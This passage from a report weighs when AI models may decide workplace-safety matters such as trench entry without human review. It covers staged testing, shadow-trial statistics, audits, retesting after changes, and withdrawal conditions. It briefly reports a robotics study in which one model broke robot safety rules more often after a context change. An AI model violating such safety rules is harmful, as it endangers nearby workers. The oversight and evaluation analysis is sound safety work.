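Five criteria cover much of what the formula misses: how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is, whether the model's input contains the necessary facts, and whether someone would notice an error before it did harm. The table applies them to five decisions. Its entries are judgements and could differ for a particular site.

| Decision | Severity of an error | Reversible? | Time available | Facts in the input? | Error visible in time? |
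|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a toolbox talk | Usually low | Yes, at the next talk | Days | Mostly | Often, if the crew knows the job |
| Assign codes to old injury reports | Low for each report | Yes | Weeks | If the reports are complete | Rarely |
| Sound an evacuation alarm after a gas reading | High if it misses a leak | Only a false alarm | Seconds | Yes, if the sensors work | A false alarm, but perhaps not a miss |
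| Let a crew into a trench after rain | High | No | Minutes to hours | Only after an inspection | Perhaps not |
| Close an accident investigation | High if the cause remains | Until the next accident | Weeks | Often incomplete | Rarely |

Whether a decision should stay with a person depends on how severe the harm could be, how much time is available, and what happens if the decision is wrong. Severity alone isn't enough to decide. The gas alarm and the trench can both involve deaths, yet requiring approval before an alarm sounds would be dangerous, while requiring an inspection before the crew enters the trench is sensible.

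Lack of time doesn't justify letting a model act without limits. The foreman at the trench may have only seconds to get people out, but he can take his time deciding whether to send them back in, even if a client's deadline makes that decision feel urgent.

The most useful criterion for deciding what a better model could change is whether the input contains the relevant facts, because even a newer model won't know about unrecorded seepage in a trench. A reviewer who has only the notes the model received won't know about it either, so the contractor would do better to send her to inspect the trench.

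Being able to see a model's errors matters most for decisions that look harmless. If a model keeps assigning trench collapses to the wrong code, no single mistake injures anyone. But a planner who searches for past collapses may not find them, and the company could go years without noticing. A person could probably find a common error like this by regularly checking a random sample of reports instead of reading every one.

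A person should make the decision if an error could kill someone and either the input lacks important facts or nobody would notice the error in time. This rule is better than scoring a decision from 1 to 5 on each criterion and adding up the results, because a high total could hide a single fatal weakness. For example, sending workers into a trench without information about its condition that morning is unsafe, however well the decision scores on other criteria. If there is no time for a person to review a decision, the model should be able to take only actions that make people safer.

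### Stopping work and permitting it

Stopping work is usually the safer mistake, because the competent person can reopen a trench that a model wrongly closed, but the harm from wrongly opening one may be irreversible. So there is a good case for letting a system stop work on its own but having a person decide when to restart. The National Law Review article would leave both decisions to people, but when a forklift is about to hit a pedestrian, there is no time for a person to decide.

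Needless stops still cost money. In the earlier example, the model raised 980 false alarms to catch 180 serious violations. If each false alarm stopped a crew at a cost of $2,000, the total would be $1.96 million, or about $10,900 for each violation caught. With 99% specificity, the cost per violation caught would be about $1,100. The contractor might accept either cost to catch violations that could bury someone, but probably not to catch missing signatures.

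False stops can also make work less safe. Morgan Lewis describes camera systems that generate hundreds of alerts in one shift, which can cause supervisors to miss the critical ones. Crews that have lost several mornings to false alarms may rush to catch up or bypass the system. The small models that flagged danger in almost every picture of a worker and an excavator would be useless for stopping work automatically, even though they would rarely miss a real danger.

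Sometimes stopping a machine is the dangerous choice. Switching off a pump could flood a trench, and a crane that stops mid-lift leaves its load hanging over the site. Someone who knows the work has to decide in advance which state is safe for each machine. A system that can only order a machine to stop may not be able to put it in that state.

When a system has authority only to stop work, people may start to treat its silence as permission to proceed. Suppose the contractor's software closes unsafe trenches and gives no signal about the rest. After a few months, the foreman may take the lack of an alarm as clearance and no longer wait for the inspection. The contractor can guard against this by requiring the competent person's approval before entry, whether or not the software has raised an alarm.

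### The case for less review

People also make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare a model with what people at that site actually do than with a perfect inspector. Few companies have measured what their people do. In the experiments described earlier, people did better on some tasks and AI on others.

Qualified people are also scarce. In recent years, OSHA and its state partners have had roughly 1,850 inspectors for about 130 million workers, or one for every 70,000. Most workplaces therefore can't count on an inspector to find what they miss, and many small firms have no safety specialist of their own.

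Because of this shortage, unnecessary review also takes reviewers away from other safety work, which the formula doesn't include. The contractor spends $500,000 reviewing 10,000 assessments and catches 10 serious misses. It might prevent more accidents if the same people spent those hours inspecting trenches, or if it spent the money on trench boxes. A company that cuts review for this reason should be able to show where the time and money went, since it could instead keep the savings.

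A firm with no safety specialist may have to choose between unreviewed help and no help. Siddique's formulas suggest that a roofing foreman who would miss many hazards by himself can do better with a chatbot's incomplete list, though an expert who relied on it could do worse.

The benefit to the less experienced foreman also depends on whether he would have started the job anyway. If he was going to send his crew onto the roof that morning, the list can make them safer. But if he was unsure about the wind and a reassuring answer from the chatbot persuades him not to wait, the crew is on the roof because of an answer that no one with more experience has checked.

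## What evidence over a system's life would justify less review?

A contractor needs more evidence than a good test score before it stops checking some of its model's answers. It can gather that evidence in stages, starting with those in which a mistake can't hurt anyone.

### Ten stages for the trench model

The pass conditions in this table are examples. The contractor should set its own before each stage begins, since it is tempting to relax a limit after seeing the result.

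| Stage | Question | Data | Example of a pass | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the readiness claim | What may the model decide, and where? | Rules, job descriptions, past accidents | Two people separately sort 50 cases into "covered" and "not covered" and agree on all of them | Whether the model can do the job |
| 2. Test offline | Can it apply the rules to complete descriptions? | New cases with answers from experts | No miss in 300 dangerous cases | How it handles real notes |
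| 3. Replay past cases | Can it work from the company's own notes? | Old inspections and accidents | It raises the hazard or asks for the missing fact | Situations that nobody recorded |
| 4. Run emergency drills | Does it help people in a hurry? | Staged collapses and leaks | Its first sentence keeps people out of danger, and nobody acts more slowly because of it | What people do in a real emergency |
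| 5. Run a shadow trial | How often is it wrong on live cases? | Current cases, with its answers hidden from the people deciding | Misses and false alarms stay below the limits | How people will use its answers |
| 6. Use it under full review | What do reviewers do with its answers? | Overrides, review times, planted omissions | Reviewers find more hazards with it than without it | What happens when review stops |
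| 7. Release a narrow class of decisions | Is it safe without review here? | One kind of low-risk decision | Audits find no serious error | Every other kind of decision |
| 8. Monitor and audit | Has performance slipped? | Random samples, near misses, complaints | The error rate stays below the limit | Errors that the auditors miss too |
| 9. Retest after a change | Does the old evidence still apply? | Stored cases and new ones | It meets the original conditions again | Rare faults in the new version |
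| 10. Withdraw | Can work continue safely without it? | A planned day without the model | Staff do the work themselves | Which past decisions were wrong |

Replaying past cases takes careful preparation. An accident file contains facts that people collected afterwards, so the contractor has to cut it back to what the foreman knew that morning. The replayed cases should also include plenty of ordinary mornings. If every long file ends in a collapse, a model can score well by treating length as a warning sign.

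In the drills, the organiser should give the model facts late and in the wrong order, and time how long the foreman takes to get a usable answer. The organiser should also run the same drill without the model for comparison.

A falling override rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers change 8% of the model's answers in the first month and 2% in the sixth, the answers may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The second explanation is more likely if reviewers also restore fewer of the hazards that the contractor has removed from some drafts to test them.

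Robotics researchers have begun to test language models in a similar order. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) plan three layers of tests for models that direct a humanoid robot working near people. The first uses typed commands and invented sensor readings, the second a simulation, and the third a real robot. They report full results only for the first layer. In early results from the simulation, the models ranked in the same order.

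Medicine has the longest experience of this approach. Drug developers start in the laboratory, then test on small groups of volunteers and then in large controlled trials, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. A hospital can test a diagnostic model in similar stages, first on old records, then silently on current patients, with the output hidden from clinicians, then with a few clinicians who see the output, and only then in a controlled trial across several wards. The silent stage alone would not have revealed the problem in the trial in Pakistan, where faulty advice lowered physicians' scores, because that effect appears only when people see the advice. The comparison with drugs is limited because a vendor may replace a model within a year, while a drug keeps the same molecule for decades.

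### Reliability targets from engineering

Engineers who build automatic shutdown systems already have a standard that covers a system's whole life, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2022) gives a simplified overview of the lifecycle, from concept and specification through design, installation and validation to operation and later modification. It also lists "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety" among the systems the standard could in principle cover.

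The overview also explains why the early and late stages matter, citing a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of the incidents and changes after commissioning in another 20%. The study is small and predates language models, but both causes apply to them, since a vague readiness claim is a faulty specification and a new prompt is a change after commissioning.

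The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). According to course slides from the University of Edinburgh, a SIL 1 function may fail between 1 and 10 of every 100 times it has to act. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Missing only 1 serious violation in 1,000 would not be enough to earn a model a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC says these levels exist because of systematic failures, such as software errors and gaps in the specification, which engineers can't predict from wear rates. The standard therefore also sets requirements for staff competence, management and each phase of the lifecycle. IEC's contents list shows that the first edition included minimum levels of independence for the people who assess safety. The vendor's benchmark for Rosie would be weak evidence by that standard,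 because it names the same two people as authors and reviewers.

Safety functions are also much easier to specify than a model's judgement. One of the IEC's examples is a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Nobody can specify as precisely when a model should judge that a trench looks unsafe.

### A shadow trial that outlasts the model

Suppose the contractor adopts 1 in 1,000 as its target for missed serious violations. With about 200 such violations a year, that would mean one miss roughly every five years. By the rule of three, the contractor needs about 3,000 serious violations without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting the target. If 2% of assessments involve a serious violation, the shadow trial must cover

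3,000 / 0.02 = 150,000 assessments

A company that made 50 assessments every day would need 3,000 days, or just over eight years. The contractor makes 10,000 a year, so it would need 15 years. If the model missed a single violation, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 violations, and the contractor's trial would take nearly 24 years.

Even a model that met the target would probably fail this trial. If it really missed 1 violation in 2,000, half the permitted rate, its chance of getting through all 3,000 without a miss would be

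(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%. The model has to be far better than the target to have a good chance of being shown to meet it.

A shadow trial can rule out a bad model much sooner. A model that misses 10% of serious violations has a 0.5% chance of catching all of the first 50, and the contractor would encounter that many in about three months. A year without a miss would support an upper limit of 1.5% on the miss rate. That may be low enough for decisions where a miss costs money, but it is hardly low enough for decisions about opening trenches.

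A vendor is unlikely to keep one version of a model in service for 15 years. If the contractor stores the notes, photographs and confirmed answers from every shadow case, it can run the next version on all of them overnight. The stored cases can't show whether crews have started taking different notes, and someone has to correct the answers whenever a rule changes. The contractor should also not share the cases with the vendor, because the next version may then be trained on them.

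### Why agreement with people is not proof

A shadow trial compares the model's decisions with people's, and people also miss violations. Suppose the 10,000 assessments in a year include 200 serious violations and the inspectors find 160 of them. A model that flags only those 160 agrees with the inspectors every time but misses 40 violations, while a model that flags all 200 appears to raise 40 false alarms.

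The contractor can have a second competent person settle the disagreements, which would show that the better model was right. This wouldn't help evaluate the first model, because it never disagrees with anyone. To find violations that both the inspectors and the model missed, someone also has to check a random sample of the cases that both cleared. There are 9,840 of these, including the 40 hidden violations, so a sample of 500 would contain about two violations. Someone has to check the sample the same morning, before the water and soil change.

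The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the inspectors find 160 violations, the model finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. The model found 120 of the inspectors' 160, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the violations, the total is

150 / 0.75 = 200

Together the inspectors' and the model's lists contain 190 different violations, which leaves about 10 that neither found. But this calculation assumes that the inspectors and the model make independent mistakes. If both tend to overlook the same things, the number missed is higher.

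Past decisions are an even weaker guide when they record what people approved rather than what they saw. If inspectors have approved 45-degree walls for years without checking for seepage, a model that copies them will score high on agreement while repeating their omission.

### Four ways to need fewer live cases

Pooling data is the most obvious way to shorten the trial. Fifteen contractors of the same size could complete 150,000 assessments in a year. They would have to use the same version of the model with the same instructions, agree on what counts as a serious violation, and work in similar conditions. If the 3,000 violations come in groups of ten near-identical cases, because each firm tends to repeat its own mistakes, they may provide only as much evidence as about 300 independent violations, and the limit would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Companies may also be unwilling to share their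 data. Siddique points out that organisations usually keep their incident databases internal because of liability and intellectual property concerns.

A contractor can also collect dangerous cases deliberately, from old accident files, staged photographs or other companies' reports. It then doesn't have to work through the 147,000 acceptable cases, but it still needs 3,000 violations, and experts would spend 500 hours confirming the answers at ten minutes each. The result applies to live work only if the collected cases are at least as hard for the model as the ones on site. Choosing cases that people find difficult doesn't ensure this, because a model can solve problems that people find hard and fail ones they find easy.

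Fixed checks around the model lower the performance required of the model itself. Suppose the model misses 1 serious violation in 100, and a separate check catches nine out of ten of those, so that together they miss 1 in 1,000. The contractor could support the model's figure with a test on 300 violations and the check's figure with a test on 30, if neither test produced a miss. This assumes that the check works as well on the violations the model misses as on any others. Testing that assumption directly would take about 30 violations that the model has missed, and at this miss rate it would take about 3,000 violations to find them.

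A good engineering reason can replace some of that evidence. A float switch in the trench detects water whether or not anyone mentions it in the notes, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the model. A second program that reads the same notes could. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar argument for cars, where the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires independent safety mechanisms. The paper argues that engineers can tolerate an AI component that fails without warning if a separate monitor detects the failure and puts the car into a safe state. This argument depends on evidence that the monitor detects enough of the failures.

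Some designers keep AI out of the safety function altogether. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) classifies AI by six usage levels, from A1, where it makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. The paper's own system, at level D, shows operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently. This is sensible, but the shutdown protects people only from the dangers that trigger it. If an operator sends someone into a room because the display shows no gas there, a wrong prediction can still hurt that person.

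The fourth option is to narrow the operating scope. If the model may clear only trenches that already have a suitable trench box, a miss is less likely to kill someone, and the contractor might accept a miss rate limit of 1 in 100. The contractor would then need 300 violations instead of 3,000. But the narrower scope produces fewer live cases, and someone has to confirm that the box is there.

### A field report with high scores

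Records from systems already in use could add to the evidence, and some look impressive. *Intelligent Reservoir Decision Support* (Mahjour and Mahjour, 2025) describes a system that combines GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to advise petroleum engineers. The paper reports that the system ran at 15 oil and gas reservoirs and achieved 96.2% "safety reliability" on 1,247 scenarios and 99.2% regulatory compliance. Over 18 months, the operators recorded no reportable high-risk incidents.

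The compliance figure is the least informative of the three. Software checked compliance by using fixed rules to match the system's recommendations to sections of the regulations. A match can show that a recommendation corresponds to a regulation, but not that it suits the conditions on site. Advice to cut a trench wall at 45 degrees matches a section of the excavation standard even when water is seeping from the soil. Mahjour and Mahjour credit the 99.2% to the system's documentation and audit trail, which also suggests that the figure reflects paperwork more than hazards.

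The scenarios came from incident reports, safety audits and simulations. If 96.2% is the share the system assessed correctly, it got about 47 of the 1,247 wrong. A separate table gives a hazard identification rate of 96.8% and a false negative rate of 0.3%. On the usual definitions, these should add up to 100%, because every hazard is either found or missed. The miss rate could therefore be 0.3% or 3.2%, and a buyer would need to know which. Even if every scenario had been a serious hazard and the system had caught them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1 in 400.

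The record of 18 months without a high-risk incident also depends on operators reporting their own incidents. Mahjour and Mahjour warn that near misses may have gone unreported and that the period may be too short to capture rare events. The record should also be compared with the number of incidents expected without the system. If the 15 sites together would have averaged one incident in that time, they would still have had a 37% chance of having none.

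The study had no randomised control group. The researchers compared wells that used the system with matched older wells and with current wells under traditional management, and they acknowledge that other differences could explain the improvements. Certified safety professionals also reviewed the system's safety recommendations, so the results reflect the combined performance of the system and its reviewers. They can't show what would have happened without that review.

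It is also unclear which system the record covers. The paper, published in September 2025, names model versions from April to June of that year, which can't have been in use for 18 months. If earlier versions did part of the work, the record covers several different systems. One subsection also opens with a leftover line that begins "Based on the code provided, here's the revised subsection", which reads like a chatbot's reply to a request for edits. That doesn't prove any result wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the incident logs before relying on the figures.

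### Qualifying the tool or the whole workflow

Tool qualification tests whether software is reliable enough for a particular job. A vendor can test a tool once and give every customer the same evidence. Workflow qualification tests whether the people and the tool together produce a good enough result, which depends on how much time the reviewers have, what they see first and whether they know the site. A model might pass tool qualification at the vendor's office but fail workflow qualification at a contractor whose reviewer has 90 seconds per checklist.

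Standards bodies are working on rules for AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside safety functions, non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is due to add requirements on the same three subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. The specification was still a draft in June 2026, when ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) noted that an appendix would cover how to classify and qualify AI tools. A trench checklist falls outside functional safety in this sense, so a contractor could use the specification as a guide but probably wouldn't have to follow it.

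Siddique objects that the draft appendix treats the model's output as correct or incorrect and then focuses on whether people can catch the errors. A plausible hazard list that leaves out a hazard contains no incorrect line, so it wouldn't count as a malfunction. He also notes that two finished analyses can look identical even if an engineer reasoned through one and only tidied up the other.

He suggests that assessors ask how people and the model divided each part of the work, whether the model finds enough hazards for people to start safely from its list, and how much of the final analysis came from the model. A company can answer the first and third questions from good records, but the second requires measurements that his formulas still lack.

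*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, presents a workflow for identifying hazards with an AI tool. An engineer describes a system, and the tool drafts requirements for the engineer to correct. The tool then proposes hazards, which the engineer reviews before the tool estimates how serious they are. These checkpoints should stop an early misunderstanding from spreading through the analysis. But the engineer still sees the tool's hazards before writing any of their own, and the article gives no test results. A company could qualify this workflow by giving the same jobs to teams with and without it, allowing both the same hours, and counting the confirmed hazards each team finds.

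That test is expensive, and the result may not apply to a firm with less experienced staff. Tool qualification is still useful as a cheaper first check, since a model that gives the wrong depth limit will probably harm any workflow. But it can't justify removing a reviewer whose contribution nobody has measured.

### What to retest after a change

Tests by Bajrami and colleagues show how an apparently harmless change can make a system more dangerous. They gave each model five safety rules, such as stopping the robot when a person is within half a metre, and ran sessions of 100 commands. In half of the sessions, the software sent the model the full conversation. In the other half, the safety rules were the same, but the software sent only the 20 most recent messages and a summary of the rest, and reported sensor readings only when they changed.

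The shorter history cut what the researchers call behavioural issues by 42 to 57% for all three commercial models. But GPT-4o-mini's full violations of the safety rules rose from an average of 3.8 to 7.2 per session, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero. Each combination had only five sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company that tracked only the total number of issues could easily have approved the change for GPT-4o-mini.

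The contractor should therefore record the model's name and version, its instructions, the documents it can search, the software that selects what it sees, and the rules in force. A draft amendment to a European railway software standard similarly emphasises tracking the versions, models and data of AI tools, especially cloud-based ones, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026). Vendors can change a cloud model without a customer noticing, so the contract should require notice of changes and let the contractor keep the old version while it tests the new one.

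How much to retest depends on what changed. After rewording a prompt, the contractor can rerun all the stored cases overnight and have someone read every answer that differs. A new version of the model also calls for fresh cases, followed by a short shadow trial. When there is a new excavation rule, the contractor needs to correct the stored answers before rerunning the cases. If the company starts work in a region with different soil, its old cases may be of little use for judging how the model handles the new trenches, and it should return to full review there until it has collected new ones.

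The contractor needs regular audits even when nobody has knowingly changed anything. Suppose the serious error rate rises to 1%. Auditing 100 random decisions a month gives a 63% chance of including at least one of these errors in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. In those three months, a model making 10,000 decisions a year would have made about 25 serious errors. The contractor can accept that delay for low-risk decisions, but not for decisions where one error could bury someone.

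### A safety case with conditions for withdrawal

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To write one, the contractor must connect each test result to a particular claim. A safety case also makes gaps easier to see, provided someone who didn't write it looks for them.

Suppose the contractor wants the model to decide, without review, whether a trench inspection form is complete. The competent person would still inspect every trench and decide whether workers can enter.

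| Claim | Evidence | Stop or restrict use if |
|---|---|---|
| A complete form never opens a trench by itself | The permit software requires the competent person's approval | Crews start to treat a complete form as clearance |
| The model notices missing entries | It found the gap in all 300 forms with an entry removed | A monthly audit finds more errors than the limit allows |
| The tests apply to the version in use | The log shows the same model, instructions and documents | The vendor changes the model without notice |
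| Staff can take over at any time | They check forms by hand one day each month | They can no longer finish the work safely that day |

The evidence for the second claim supports a miss rate of no more than about 1%, which would be far too high for opening trenches. That rate may be acceptable here because a missing signature rarely hurts anyone and the inspection still takes place. If the contractor later drops the inspection, the first claim fails and the rest of the argument no longer justifies this use of the model.

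Someone on site needs the authority to switch the model off without first proving that it is at fault. The contractor then has to find the decisions the faulty version made. It can do this only if it logged the model version with each decision. It should start with decisions about trenches that are still open.
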